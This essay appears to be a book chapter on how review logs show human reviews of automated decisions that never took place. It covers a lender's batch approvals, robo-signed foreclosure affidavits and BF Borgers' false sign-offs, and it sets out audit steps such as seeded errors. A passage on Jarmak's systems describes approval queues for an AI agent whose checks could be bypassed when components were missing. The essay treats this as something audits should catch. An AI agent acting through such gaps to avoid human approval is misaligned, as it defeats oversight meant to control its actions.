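The written scope matters most for unusual cases. An assistant who can reliably check whether an applicant is over 18 may not recognise a forged identity document, and should know when to pass a case on. The expert's sample has to include cases that the delegate approved without comment, because a delegate who misses a problem won't flag it. If the delegate gets 5% of cases wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, though the expert still has to notice it. Even if the sample shows that the delegate is reliable, the expert hasn't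 reviewed the cases outside it.

Reddy's arrangement failed because unqualified assistants did the readings and the reports carried his name. The Israeli students' case is less clear-cut. Some may have been competent to do the work they did under a doctor's login, but the hospital couldn't tell from the log which entries were theirs. Even at Aetna, nurses could properly have summarised the records if the doctor had then checked the important parts, which is roughly what Iinuma's second statement describes.

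### A nurse who is better than the physician

A hospital uses software to recommend which patients can go home, and its policy requires a physician to review each recommendation. The physician is busy, so an experienced nurse does the reviews under the physician's login. On a set of old cases with 50 known mistakes, the nurse catches 45 and the physician 35. If the software makes 200 unsafe recommendations in a year and each catches mistakes at the same rate as in the old cases, the nurse will stop 180 of them, and the physician would have stopped 140.

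The delegation protects 40 more patients from an unsafe discharge, so requiring the physician to resume the reviews would make care worse. Someone could reasonably ask why the name in the log matters.

This matters first to the hospital, because its records credit the physician with the nurse's results and nobody learns that the nurse is better at this job. If the nurse leaves and the physician resumes the reviews, more patients will go home too early, and the hospital will not know why. When one of the 20 mistakes that the nurse misses harms a patient, investigators will question a physician who never saw the case. And if the hospital tells patients that a physician reviewed their discharge, that statement is false, however good the nurse's review was.

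The hospital can keep the nurse, who is the better reviewer, and correct the record. It should name the nurse as the reviewer in its policy, provide a separate login with the power to stop a discharge, and have the physician examine a sample. If the law reserves the decision for a physician, a new policy can't change that. The nurse can still examine every case first and mark the evidence that matters, but the physician has to look at that evidence before deciding.

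The nurse's reviews can count towards effective coverage because the test results are evidence of the nurse's competence and the nurse could stop a discharge. If the hospital had never tested the nurse, it would have no good grounds for counting those reviews. If the log contained only the physician's name, the hospital couldn't tell which reviews the nurse had done.

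## How audit records come to show reviews that did not happen

A typical line in the lender's review log is "20551, approved, r.meyer, 14 May, 16:42:07". It shows only that a person or program using the r.meyer account set case 20551 to "approved" at that time. A manager who reads it will probably infer that an officer called Meyer opened the file, checked it against the model's recommendation and agreed, but the line doesn't record any of those steps.

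All 6,000 refusals have a line like this, including the 4,200 that officers approved in batches, the 900 that a timer released and the 600 that temporary staff decided under officers' logins. Nobody had to tamper with the log to produce these lines. When the timer runs out, for instance, the account field has to be filled, so a developer set the software to enter the name of the officer whose queue the case was in.

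### One batch, line by line

At 16:41 on 14 May, Meyer opened the queue of refusals for low income. The screen listed 50 of them, cases 20551 to 20600. Meyer scrolled to the bottom, ticked "select all" and clicked "Approve". This took about 40 seconds, and Meyer didn't open any of the files. The software then wrote 50 lines in the log.

| Field | What the 50 lines contain | What happened |
|---|---|---|
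| Case | 50 different numbers | Meyer ticked one box |
| Action | "Approved", 50 times | Meyer clicked once |
| Account | r.meyer | Meyer had logged in personally |
| Time | 16:42:07 to 16:42:09 | The software took two seconds to write the lines |
| Reason | "Income below policy minimum" | The software copied the model's reason |

Meyer did approve 50 refusals, so it's hard to call any of these fields false. But the 50 lines look like 50 separate judgements, and a reader will assume that the reason given is Meyer's own. In case 20568, the model had misread the applicant's income, yet the line for that case differs from the others only in the case number and the time.

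Anyone who checks the approval times to the second can see that the files were approved in a batch. But if the lender's monthly report shows only dates, 50 approvals on 14 May would look like a reasonable day's work, since reading 50 files at five minutes each takes four hours and ten minutes.

### Known flaws in event logs

Process mining researchers reconstruct how organisations work from software logs, which can be misleading. Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *Event Log Imperfection Patterns*, described 11 recurring flaws in these logs, without claiming that the list was complete. Andrews, Emamjome and colleagues (2022), in *Root-cause Analysis of Process-data Quality Problems*, looked for the causes. Several of the flaws can make a missing review look like a real one, though neither team was studying sham reviews.

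One such pattern is "form-based event capture". When a user fills in a form and clicks "Save", some systems log every field as a separate event with the same timestamp. Some also log fields that the user didn't change, so a person who reopens a form and leaves it creates entries for work that nobody did. If the lender's form had boxes for "income checked" and "identity checked", an officer who only corrected a telephone number could create records of two new checks. As with Meyer's click, the software turns a single action into many entries, but here they all belong to one case instead of being spread across many.

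A "homonymous label" is one name for events that mean different things. In the lender's log, "approved" can mean that an officer read the file, that an officer ticked a box above a list, or that 24 hours passed. Any total of these entries is therefore ambiguous too. *Log Event*, a manual page for a Hyland document-management product, explains that the software calculates its "Reviews Completed" figure from the number of logged events, and that a review counts as complete once someone has marked it approved or rejected. That's a reasonable way to track progress, but the figure includes clicks made without a review.

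The account field is ambiguous too, as the temporary staff's borrowed logins and the timer show.

The times in an audit log can be misleading because they may show when work was entered rather than when it was done. *Eventsourcing Patterns* (2022), a guide for software developers, describes a common design in which the database adds the current time when it writes an event. This is usually also when the event happened, but not if people do the work on paper first. Fluxicon's *Data Quality Problems in Process Mining and What To Do About Them* (2016) describes employees who took insurance claims to their desks, worked on them there, and entered everything into the computer at the end of the week. The log made it look as if they had rushed through all the work in one session. So 50 approvals logged on a Friday afternoon could have been clicked through as a batch, or they could have been reviewed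 carefully during the week and entered together.

A completion time also doesn't show how long the work took. The documentation for Appian, a tool for building business software, includes an instruction to always record when an action completes. If the record has no start time, an eight-second review and an eight-minute review produce the same entry.

If people type the times themselves, the log can show events in the wrong order, a flaw that Suriadi and colleagues call "inadvertent time travel". In their "midnight problem", someone records an event just after midnight but forgets to change the date. Suppose a refusal letter goes out at 23:50 on 14 May and an officer approves it 20 minutes later, at 00:10, but enters the date as 14 May. The log then shows the approval almost a whole day before the letter.

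A mandatory reason field doesn't ensure that the reviewer had a reason. *Digital Health Data Imperfection Patterns and Their Manifestations* (Goel, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2023) mentions clinicians who type a single space into a mandatory field so that the form will save. A reader would notice the blank, but could mistake default text for an answer. Hyland's software lets an administrator set an event's details to a constant value, which gives every entry the same text. The lender's software copies the model's reason into each entry, so the record shows specific, plausible explanations that no officer wrote.

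The log also doesn't record whether Meyer opened the files. Andrews and colleagues point out that many systems keep a traditional log of changes, which wasn't designed to follow a process. Reading a file changes nothing, so it leaves no entry in such a log. The log doesn't record what was on the screen either. In the forum discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician rejected an AI recommendation, which model version produced it and what confidence score the clinician saw. If the lender retrains its model in June and then reruns a May application, the score may differ from the one Meyer saw.

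Finally, a case can be missing because an upstream filter settled it or because it was left out when someone prepared the data for the auditor. Andrews and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital whose log contains fewer emergency patients than the hospital treated. Staff had recorded everyone, but privacy rules stopped the person who extracted the data from releasing records for some groups. The researchers warn that whoever extracts the data can also omit cases that seem irrelevant or that they would rather hide.

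Targets can change what a record means without making any entry wrong. Australian hospitals received financial incentives for getting an agreed percentage of patients out of the emergency department within four hours. Many then opened short-stay units, which were physically attached to the emergency department but separate from it in the computer system. Andrews and colleagues expected this to produce many more recorded stays of just under four hours, and Queensland's figures showed that increase. The units may well have been good for patients who needed monitoring, but someone who read only the log would have concluded that patients were leaving sooner, when some had been moved to a short-stay unit.

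Specialists miss these problems too. Andrews and colleagues cite a review of 152 process-mining case studies and report that only a small minority dealt with data quality in an informed way. The usual result, which they call "garbage in – gospel out", is that people trust findings drawn from bad data.

### What a tamper-proof log protects

Some organisations respond to doubts about their records by making the log impossible to alter unnoticed. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. The software calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

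*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the entry, *h*ₙ its code and H the hash function. If someone later changes line 18 of Meyer's batch from "approved" to "rejected", its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. (The auditor needs a copy of the latest code from somewhere the lender can't reach, because otherwise a person who controls the log could recalculate the whole chain.)

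Meyer's 50 lines would pass this check because nobody has changed them since the software wrote them, so the codes match. The chain protects an entry only once it is written, so it cannot show that the review beforehand never happened. A digital signature has the same limit, since it shows that someone used Meyer's key but not that Meyer read anything. A chain also cannot reveal a case that never reached the log.

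A hash chain still makes it harder to add an approval before an audit and place it earlier in the log. It also preserves suspicious details, such as 50 approvals in two seconds. The "immutable audit trail" that a supplier advertises offers good protection against people changing the record afterwards, but the lender's problem is that the log recorded reviews that never happened.

### The foreclosure affidavits

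In the autumn of 2010, allegations spread that American mortgage companies were "robo-signing" court documents, or signing them without checking the facts. In about half the states, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. An employee of the mortgage company usually states what the borrower owes in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, and a notary witnesses the signature. Courts rely heavily on these affidavits to decide cases without hearing witnesses, according to the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) by three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS.

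The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG) investigated five of the companies. HUD OIG's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) draws on sworn testimony from 17 people. Employees signed statements that they had personal knowledge of the facts when they had none. Many checked only that the document listed them as the signer, and some signed during unrelated meetings. One manager testified that a vice president had assured her the information was verified, so she "just simply needed to locate the sticky" and sign there.

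The ten most prolific signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents in two years. One manager signed 8,884 in July 2010. If she had spent 21 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had about 68 seconds for each document. These counts are probably too low, because the bank supplied data for only about a third of the relevant foreclosures.

Several further checks should have caught this:

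- Notaries often didn't see anyone sign. One said the bank expected him to notarise 75 to 80 documents an hour, and another notarised her own signature twice.
- Quality-control staff testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.
- Personnel in India verified the amounts owed, but employees who testified couldn't explain how.
- In October 2010 the bank announced that its own review had found no problems, though it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

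Each of these steps added a stamp, a signature or a statement to the file, but no one learned anything more about the borrower's debt. A judge could not have told from the sworn and notarised document alone whether its signer had checked the figures.

Bank of America wasn't unusual. The regulators examined 14 companies that together handled more than two-thirds of the market, and found that signers often hadn't checked the documents personally. They also criticised the lack of an audit trail linking the figures in the affidavits to the companies' internal records. Audits at all 14 companies had missed specific weaknesses. The regulators learned about the signing practices mainly from staff interviews and the companies' own assessments, which suggests that the affidavits alone would not have revealed them.

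Most of the debts seem to have been real. The regulators reviewed about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the companies generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. When an affidavit gave the wrong amount, the error was typically less than $500, and nearly half of these errors went against the borrower. HUD OIG checked the arithmetic in seven affidavits and found interest errors of $16 to $470, but the outstanding loan amount was right in all seven.

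The regulators found a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or the company had approved a trial of easier repayments. A signer who read the file would have had a chance to notice, though the companies could fairly say that reading the files would seldom have changed the outcome. The regulators couldn't estimate how many foreclosures should have stopped. They hadn't examined full payment histories, so they might have missed borrowers whose payments the company had misapplied, and a promise that an employee made by telephone might not have been recorded in any file.

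In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with Bank of America and four other companies.

### BF Borgers

At the audit firm BF Borgers, work carried the names of supposed reviewers who, unlike the signers at Bank of America, had not signed it themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to have an outside accountant audit their accounts. The auditor documents each step in "workpapers", and an engagement quality reviewer must check and approve the work before the firm can issue its report. In May 2024, the SEC charged BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings (SEC, 2024).

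The SEC found that staff had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The copies described planning meetings that never took place and included approvals by Borgers, the partner in charge, and a quality reviewer, neither of whom had reviewed the work. At least 1,625 filings and disclosures, or at least 75% of those that relied on the firm's work, lacked a quality review, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024), which quotes the order.

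BF Borgers's software let the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer sign off on each workpaper separately. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one staff member usernames to enter all three sign-offs. The log therefore appeared to show approvals from three people in three roles. Any control that relies on separate approvals can fail this way if the organisation treats separate accounts as proof of separate people.

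Clients had little chance of noticing the false sign-offs. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024) points out that the order mentions no warning signs visible to them, since the evidence lay in internal workpapers and sign-off times. Those times, which were accurate and are now part of the case against the firm, show that the same staff member entered all three sign-offs within seconds of one another. If the software had recorded only the date, three approvals on one day would have looked normal.

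The volume of work was also suspicious. A 2021 inspection by the audit regulator, quoted by Hamilton & Associates Law Group, found that one partner was responsible for 147 audits of public companies. Someone working 2,000 hours a year on nothing else would have less than 14 hours for each audit.

The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings. The deception was deliberate, unlike most of what produced the lender's log, but the firm's entries look much the same as those the lender's temporary staff made under officers' logins.

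### What the EU AI Act requires organisations to log

The EU AI Act also has logging rules for high-risk systems. Like the Act's oversight duties, they will apply to the lender's model from 2 December 2027.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
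| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the minimum period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor how it operates in use. These purposes mostly concern the system's behaviour, and the article doesn't generally require a record of who reviewed an output, what that person opened or how long they took. A lender could keep every score its model produced and every error message, and still have no record of what Meyer did on 14 May.

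The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even this rule, the strictest, doesn't require a record of what those people looked at.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in a company's compliance with the Act. The software treats an operator's ID, an input reference and several other items as mandatory fields in any high-risk system's log. These are sensible to record, but Article 12 contains no such general list, and a company that records them all still can't show that its operators examined anything.

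The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the lender deletes its logs after six months, it complies with Article 26(6) but no longer has the evidence when an applicant complains in the seventh month. Its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance is a better guide to how long it should keep the logs.

### Who the record blames

If the applicant in case 20568 sues, the lender's lawyers will look up the log and find Meyer's name. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. Her term for a person in Meyer's position is a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

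Operators took much of the blame for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They had believed that a valve was closed because of a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. Similarly, an "approved" entry in a review log shows only that an approval was recorded, not whether anyone reviewed the decision.

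A serious reply to Elish is that people should answer for what they sign. Bank of America's signers swore that they had personal knowledge, and judges were entitled to believe them. The signers did not need training in mortgage law to know whether they had read a document. Signers who never face consequences have little reason to refuse to sign, and often only a refusal would force managers to hire more people.

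The reply is convincing about the false oath but much less so about the system that produced it. Bank of America assessed staff on how many documents they processed per hour. Two employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notary process and that management told them to continue, although one of the managers said she didn't recall this. Someone who refused would probably have lost the work to a colleague who would do it. HUD OIG nevertheless recommended sanctions against notaries and attorneys who might have broken professional rules, and none against the managers who set the targets, though it left its wider recommendations for a later memo. In the BF Borgers case, by contrast, the SEC penalised both the firm and the owner who had given the instructions.

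A fair rule would hold signers responsible for what they asserted and managers responsible for the conditions they signed under. What Meyer asserted by clicking "Approve" depends on what the lender had told its officers. If it had told them that clicking the button confirms they have examined the file, Meyer made 50 false statements. If it had told them only to clear the queue, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever added the "select all" box and set a target of 60 cases an hour.

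The log is a poor basis for applying this rule because it records "approved" under the names of three officers who bear very different degrees of blame. Meyer clicked through a batch. A temporary employee decided the second officer's cases using that officer's password, which the officer may or may not have handed over willingly. The third officer was on holiday when the timer released the cases in that officer's queue.

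## How to test whether the reviews took place

Auditors of US public companies often have to test "management review controls", in which a manager compares figures such as monthly spending with a forecast and investigates large differences. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the staff of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), warns that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that such a control is effective.

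The staff wrote the alert because inspectors kept finding poor tests of controls. In 46 of 309 audits (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. Weak testing of management reviews was one of several common faults.

The alert gives the staff's views and isn't a rule. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page still listed it in December 2025, although the standard it explains, Auditing Standard No. 5, is now AS 2201. Auditors still have trouble testing controls. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, inspectors found significant deficiencies in six of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed in 2025. Most of the deficiencies concerned tests of controls or direct checks of the accounts, but the figures don't separate management reviews from other controls.

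The alert covers financial reporting, so it doesn't bind the lender's auditors, but its method suits the lender's problem. In its worked example, four branch managers compare their expenses with last year's and with a forecast. For selected months, the auditor obtains the figures a manager used, repeats the comparison and checks whether the manager noticed the same differences. At the lender, the auditor would open an applicant's file and work out what a careful officer should have found.

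The PCAOB staff also repeat the standard's warning that auditors can't infer from an absence of errors in the accounts that a control works. Similarly, the lender can't conclude from a low number of complaints by applicants that its reviews work.

### Why a larger sample would also pass

An auditor picks 25 of the lender's 6,000 recommended refusals at random and looks them up in the review log. All 25 have an entry with an officer's name and a time, so the control passes. A larger sample would give the same result, because all 6,000 cases have an entry.

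A sample of 25 is large enough to test whether the files have entries. If all 25 do, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 11% of the 6,000 lack one. But the auditor tested the wrong attribute and still needs to test whether a qualified officer examined each file before a refusal went out, as the lender promised.

A sample of 25 cases would be plenty if the auditor tested the right attribute, which is whether an officer examined the file. If officers had examined only 5% of the files, the auditor should expect one or two of the 25 to pass. Even if officers had examined 90%, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one unexamined file.

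The auditor needs evidence from outside the review log to find out whether an officer examined a particular file. The steps below start with records the lender already has and end with tests that take up reviewers' time.

### Step 1: Reconcile decisions with reviews

The auditor should start with the decisions that reached applicants, because a case that bypassed the review may have left nothing in the log. The lender's auditor gets a list of the refusal letters sent in May from the company that prints and posts them, and checks each case number against the review log.

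A letter with no review entry suggests that the decision bypassed review. If a letter went out before its approval, the review came too late. An approval without a letter may only mean that the letter is late, but someone should explain why it is missing.

An auditor who uses a report from the review team also needs to check the query that produced it. The PCAOB staff criticised audit firms that relied on computer-generated reports without testing how the software had selected the data. A query that selects only cases marked "reviewed" will show 100% coverage every month, regardless of how many cases the officers actually reviewed.

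In May the model recommended 6,000 refusals. The printing company posted 5,994 letters, and officers granted loans in the other six cases. The log has an earlier approval for every letter, so the lender passes this step, but the housing office with the upstream filter would have failed it.

### Step 2: Compare the log with the officers' capacity

The lender's four officers each had 15 hours for reviews in May, or 3,600 minutes in total. The lender had assumed that a careful reading takes five minutes. The auditor times the officers on a sample of complete files, including the bank statements, and finds that a careful reading takes 12 minutes on average. At that speed, the officers could have reviewed 300 cases in May.

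The log contains 6,000 reviews. In the time available, the officers could have spent an average of 36 seconds on each. Even at five minutes per file, they could have reviewed only 720, or 12%.

This calculation sets a ceiling. It doesn't identify the cases that officers read, or show that they spent the 60 hours reading.

Ghanem also suggests tracking the length of the queue. A team that can review 300 cases a month and receives 6,000 should have a backlog of thousands. If the queue is empty at the end of each month, most cases are being cleared without a careful reading.

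### Step 3: Look for identical times and impossible speeds

The auditor sorts the approvals by account and time, then calculates the gap between each approval and the next. In May's log, 4,200 approvals fall into 84 groups of 50, and each group took only two or three seconds, which is too short for anyone to have opened and read 50 files.

In another 900 cases, the approval came exactly 24 hours after the case entered the queue. An officer might do that once by chance, but 900 such approvals suggest that a timer approved the cases automatically.

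Averages can hide these patterns. If officers spent 12 minutes on each of 300 cases and almost no time on the other 5,700, the average would be about 36 seconds, which describes none of the cases. For the same reason, a list of individual review times would be more informative about Cigna's doctors than the disputed average of 1.2 seconds.

### Step 4: Match approvals to files, workstations and shifts

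The remaining 900 approvals came one at a time and at believable intervals. To check them, the auditor needs three other sets of records:

- The document system's access log, which the lender keeps for security, contains every time an account opened a file.
- The login records identify the workstation that each account was using.
- The staff rota shows who was at work.

The auditor compares all 6,000 approvals with these records.

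| Approvals | Had the account opened the file first? | Where did the approval come from? | Was the named officer at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 in batches | No | The officer's workstation | Yes |
| 900 at exactly 24 hours | No | No workstation | Sometimes |
| 600 one at a time | Yes | Desks used by temporary staff | Often not |
| 300 one at a time | Yes | The officer's workstation | Yes |

An officer might have approved the 600 cases from a borrowed desk, so the auditor asks the temporary staff, who confirm that they approved the cases themselves under officers' logins. Even if they read the files carefully, the lender had never tested whether they could recognise a wrong refusal, and nobody had given them the authority to grant a loan.

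A qualified officer with power to change the outcome examined the remaining 300 cases before the letters went out. Formal coverage is 100%, but effective coverage is 300 out of 6,000, or 5%.

The auditor should check that the systems' clocks agree before relying on this comparison. If one runs three minutes fast, an officer who approved a refusal two minutes after opening the file can appear to have approved it before opening the file.

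The same kind of comparison helped expose Reddy, the radiologist who signed reports on scans he hadn't viewed.

### Step 5: Compare reversals with the model's error rate

To judge whether six reversals are too few, the lender needs to know how many of the 6,000 recommended refusals were wrong. It asks two experienced credit officers from another department to assess a random sample of 500 of them, using the original files. The officers don't see the model's recommendations, and the lender mixes in applications that the model recommended granting so that they can't guess them. Each officer decides alone, and then they discuss any disagreements.

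They conclude that the lender should have granted 20 of the 500 loans, which gives the model an error rate of 4% on recommended refusals. If that rate holds for all 6,000, about 240 were wrong.

| How the case passed the review | Cases | Wrong refusals expected | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a batch | 4,200 | 168 | 0 |
| By timer | 900 | 36 | 0 |
| Temporary staff decided | 600 | 24 | 0 |
| A qualified officer examined it | 300 | 12 | 6 |
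| Total | 6,000 | 240 | 6 |

The auditor rereads the six reversals and agrees with all of them. The control therefore caught 6 of about 240 wrong refusals, or 2.5%. About 234 people who should have received a loan did not.

The review process failed in two separate ways. About 228 of the missed errors were in cases that no qualified officer examined, and officers missed another six in files they did read. If officers had read every file and still caught half the errors, they would have stopped about 120.

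The 4% is an estimate from 20 errors in a sample of 500, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%. The true number of wrong refusals is therefore probably between 155 and 365. The control would have caught between 1.6% and 3.9% of them, which is very poor even at the upper end.

The officers' own catch rate of 50% is much less certain. The 300 files they read might easily contain 6 or 18 errors instead of 12, especially if they chose the cases that looked doubtful. Someone else would have to reread all 300 to find out, which would take about 60 hours.

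Ghanem proposes the same comparison between reversals and the machine's measured error rate. He argues that someone who never reverses a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This claim is too strong for a small number of cases. With a 4% error rate, there is about a 13% chance that a set of 50 recommended refusals contains no errors, in which case an officer who read them all carefully would have none to reverse. The argument is convincing for the 5,700 cases with no reversals.

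### Step 6: Plant known errors

An auditor can directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by placing known ones, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Anthropic measured the catch rate this way when it showed testers a dangerous command.

The auditor could set up the test like this:

1. Take mistakes the model has made before, such as counting a repaid debt as outstanding, and build realistic files around them with invented applicants.
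2. Add similar files in which the refusal is correct. Otherwise a reviewer who reversed every case would get a perfect score.
3. Block everything that would normally follow a decision, including letters, entries in credit records and data for retraining the model.
4. Spread the files across the whole queue, so that some can end up in batches, reach the timer or go to temporary staff.
5. Decide in advance what counts as catching the error.

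*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes a similar test for people who supervise AI agents. The firm occasionally inserts a proposed action that is wrong, intercepts it before it can take effect, and records whether the reviewer noticed.

The lender's auditor plants 40 errors in June, and reviewers catch five of them, or 12.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson score interval is a standard way to calculate the range:

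(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of planted errors caught (0.125), *n* is the number planted (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 5% to 26%.

That interval is narrow enough to conclude that the reviews miss most errors, since even the upper end means missing about three in four, but too wide to tell whether a small change to the review screen has helped. If the auditor planted 160 errors and reviewers caught the same share, the interval would narrow to about 8% to 19%. But planted files take reviewers' time while real applicants wait. Reading 40 of them carefully would use 8 of the officers' 60 hours, and the correct refusals in the test would use more.

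The June result is better than the 2.5% for May, and the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. By June the staff knew about the audit and may have been reading more files. The planted errors may also have been easier to see than the model's usual mistakes. A seeded test measures how people review during the test, so it can't replace the analysis of May's records.

The lender shouldn't use this test to rank its officers. If each officer received ten of the errors, one who caught none could still plausibly have a true catch rate of more than a quarter.

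The lender also can't tell from a low score why reviewers missed the errors. Ghanem recommends regularly testing whether reviewers can do the task without the machine's help. Suppose the officers get the same 40 files in a quiet room, with plenty of time and no recommendation on the screen. If they catch 35 errors, they know how to do the job, and the lender should look at the queue, the screen and the targets before it pays for more training.

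### Step 7: Try to get past the review

The steps so far can miss a bypass that nobody used in the months under test. To find such a bypass, the auditor has to try to make a decision take effect without a proper approval.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an approval queue that failed an audit. Jarmak had built the queue so that an AI agent could prepare certain actions but a person had to approve them. The audit found that some scripts carried on when a component they needed was missing, and that commands could run without the checks the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could therefore report that it had an approval step while an action bypassed the person.

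Another of Jarmak's systems was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug. When a program it needed was missing, it stopped blocking them. The project documented this weakness and didn't count the check as coverage just because it was installed.

Both examples come from one author's own systems, so they don't show how common such failures are. Jarmak also acknowledges that there is little research on auditing human approval. But Jarmak designed the queue specifically to keep certain decisions for people and still needed an audit to find the ways round it. A lender that bought its review software probably knows less about how that software can fail.

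Jarmak recommends testing in a contained environment by removing each component that the approval step depends on, one at a time. The tester also tries rejections, changes, cancellations, time limits, expired approvals and other routes to the same action, and then checks what the system did. At the lender, an engineer could set up a copy of the system that can't send letters, and the auditor could try the following:

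- Leave a recommended refusal untouched for 25 hours.
- Reject a refusal and check that the loan offer goes out.
- Approve a refusal, change the applicant's income, and see whether the system asks for a new approval.
- Switch off the login service and see whether cases wait.

The untouched refusal would have exposed the timer in just over a day, even if no case had reached the time limit in May.

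### Step 8: Observe and interview

Some practices, such as the nurses' scanning of copied wristbands, leave no useful record, so the auditor should also sit with several officers while they work. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so observation is weak evidence of what they do on an ordinary day, but it is better evidence of whether a proper review is possible. An officer who tries to follow every step may find that seeing a bank statement takes three passwords, or that the scanned pages are too blurred to read.

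Jarmak suggests interviewing reviewers about which risk they think they are checking for, and comparing their answers with what the system does. An officer who is looking for fraud and assumes that another team has checked the model's figures could read every file and still miss most of the model's mistakes.

The auditor can put the same practical questions separately to the officers, the temporary staff, their manager and the engineer who maintains the queue:

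- What happens to cases that are still waiting at the end of the day?
- Who approves cases when an officer is on holiday?
- Which refusal did you last reverse, and what did you have to do afterwards?
- Has anyone else used your login?

By comparing the engineer's and the manager's answers, the auditor can find gaps that neither answer would reveal alone, such as a timer that the engineer mentions but the manager has never heard of.

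Interviews alone are not enough. The PCAOB staff describe audit firms that tested important controls three to six months before the end of the year, and after that only asked whether anything had changed. The lender's auditor should check interview answers against the records, and should repeat the main tests after a change to the model, the software or the team.

The tester's independence also matters. The PCAOB staff point out that people are less objective if they report to those responsible for the control. The head of credit set the lender's target of 60 cases an hour, so someone who works for the head of credit shouldn't lead the audit.

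### How each measure can mislead

All of these measures can make a real review look like a sham, and most can make a sham look real.

| Measure | A real review that looks bad | A missing review that looks good |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Officers worked overtime that nobody recorded | Officers had enough hours on the rota but spent them on other work |
| Approval speed | An expert needed only one fact, or officers did the work earlier and entered it together | Someone spaced out the clicks, or wrote a script to do it |
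| Viewing time | The officer read a printed copy | The officer left the file open over lunch |
| File openings | The officer had saved a copy the day before | The software opens the file automatically with each case |
| Reversal rate | The model was right about the cases this officer received | Officers reversed cases to meet a quota |
| Seeded errors | The planted "error" was a matter of opinion | Staff recognised the test files and warned one another |

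A quota for reversals can do a lot of damage while making the reversal rate look right. Suppose the head of credit learns that 4% of the recommended refusals are wrong and tells the officers to reverse that share, 240 a month. If they pick 240 cases at random, they will catch about ten wrong refusals and grant about 230 loans that the lender should have refused. The reversal rate will be exactly 4%, as it would be if the officers had found every error.

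In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) recommends that auditors check how often reviewers reject or correct the system's output, why, and how long they take. Ahn warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and also recommends examining individual cases. At the lender, rereading 20 of the 240 reversals would soon expose the quota, because in most of them the officers would have had no good reason to disagree with the model.

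An overall rate can also hide differences between types of case. Jarmak points out that a combined figure can stay the same while the rates behind it move in opposite directions. For example, officers might start reversing more refusals based on identity documents, which are quick to check, and fewer based on disputed income. The lender should therefore calculate a separate rate for each reason for refusal.

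So far, little evidence shows how well these measures work in practice. Ahn's paper is conceptual and reports no data, Ghanem presents his main claims as hypotheses, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is a draft circulated for comment. The individual ideas make sense, but an auditor shouldn't copy a pass mark from any of these papers.

Using several measures that are hard to fake together is safer than relying on one. An officer can produce long viewing times by leaving files open, but that won't help the officer catch planted errors. Staff who learn to spot the planted files will still reverse too few of the model's real mistakes. If the measures disagree, the auditor should read the files and find out why.

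### Testing the control without spying on staff

Much of this evidence is about employees, such as when they were at work, which computer they used and how long they kept a file open. Ahn notes that the logs an audit needs can also create privacy and surveillance risks, and recommends restricting who can see them, how long the organisation keeps them and what it may use them for. In some countries the employer also has legal duties before it starts. In Germany, for example, a works council generally has a say over software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

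Careless monitoring can make the reviews worse. If officers think the lender will punish slow work, they'll hurry through the complicated files that most need their attention. If it punishes people who admit to sharing a login, the next temporary employee will deny it. The lender can reduce both problems by telling staff that it tests the review process, promising not to use the results in appraisals, and keeping that promise. It doesn't have to announce when planted errors will appear.

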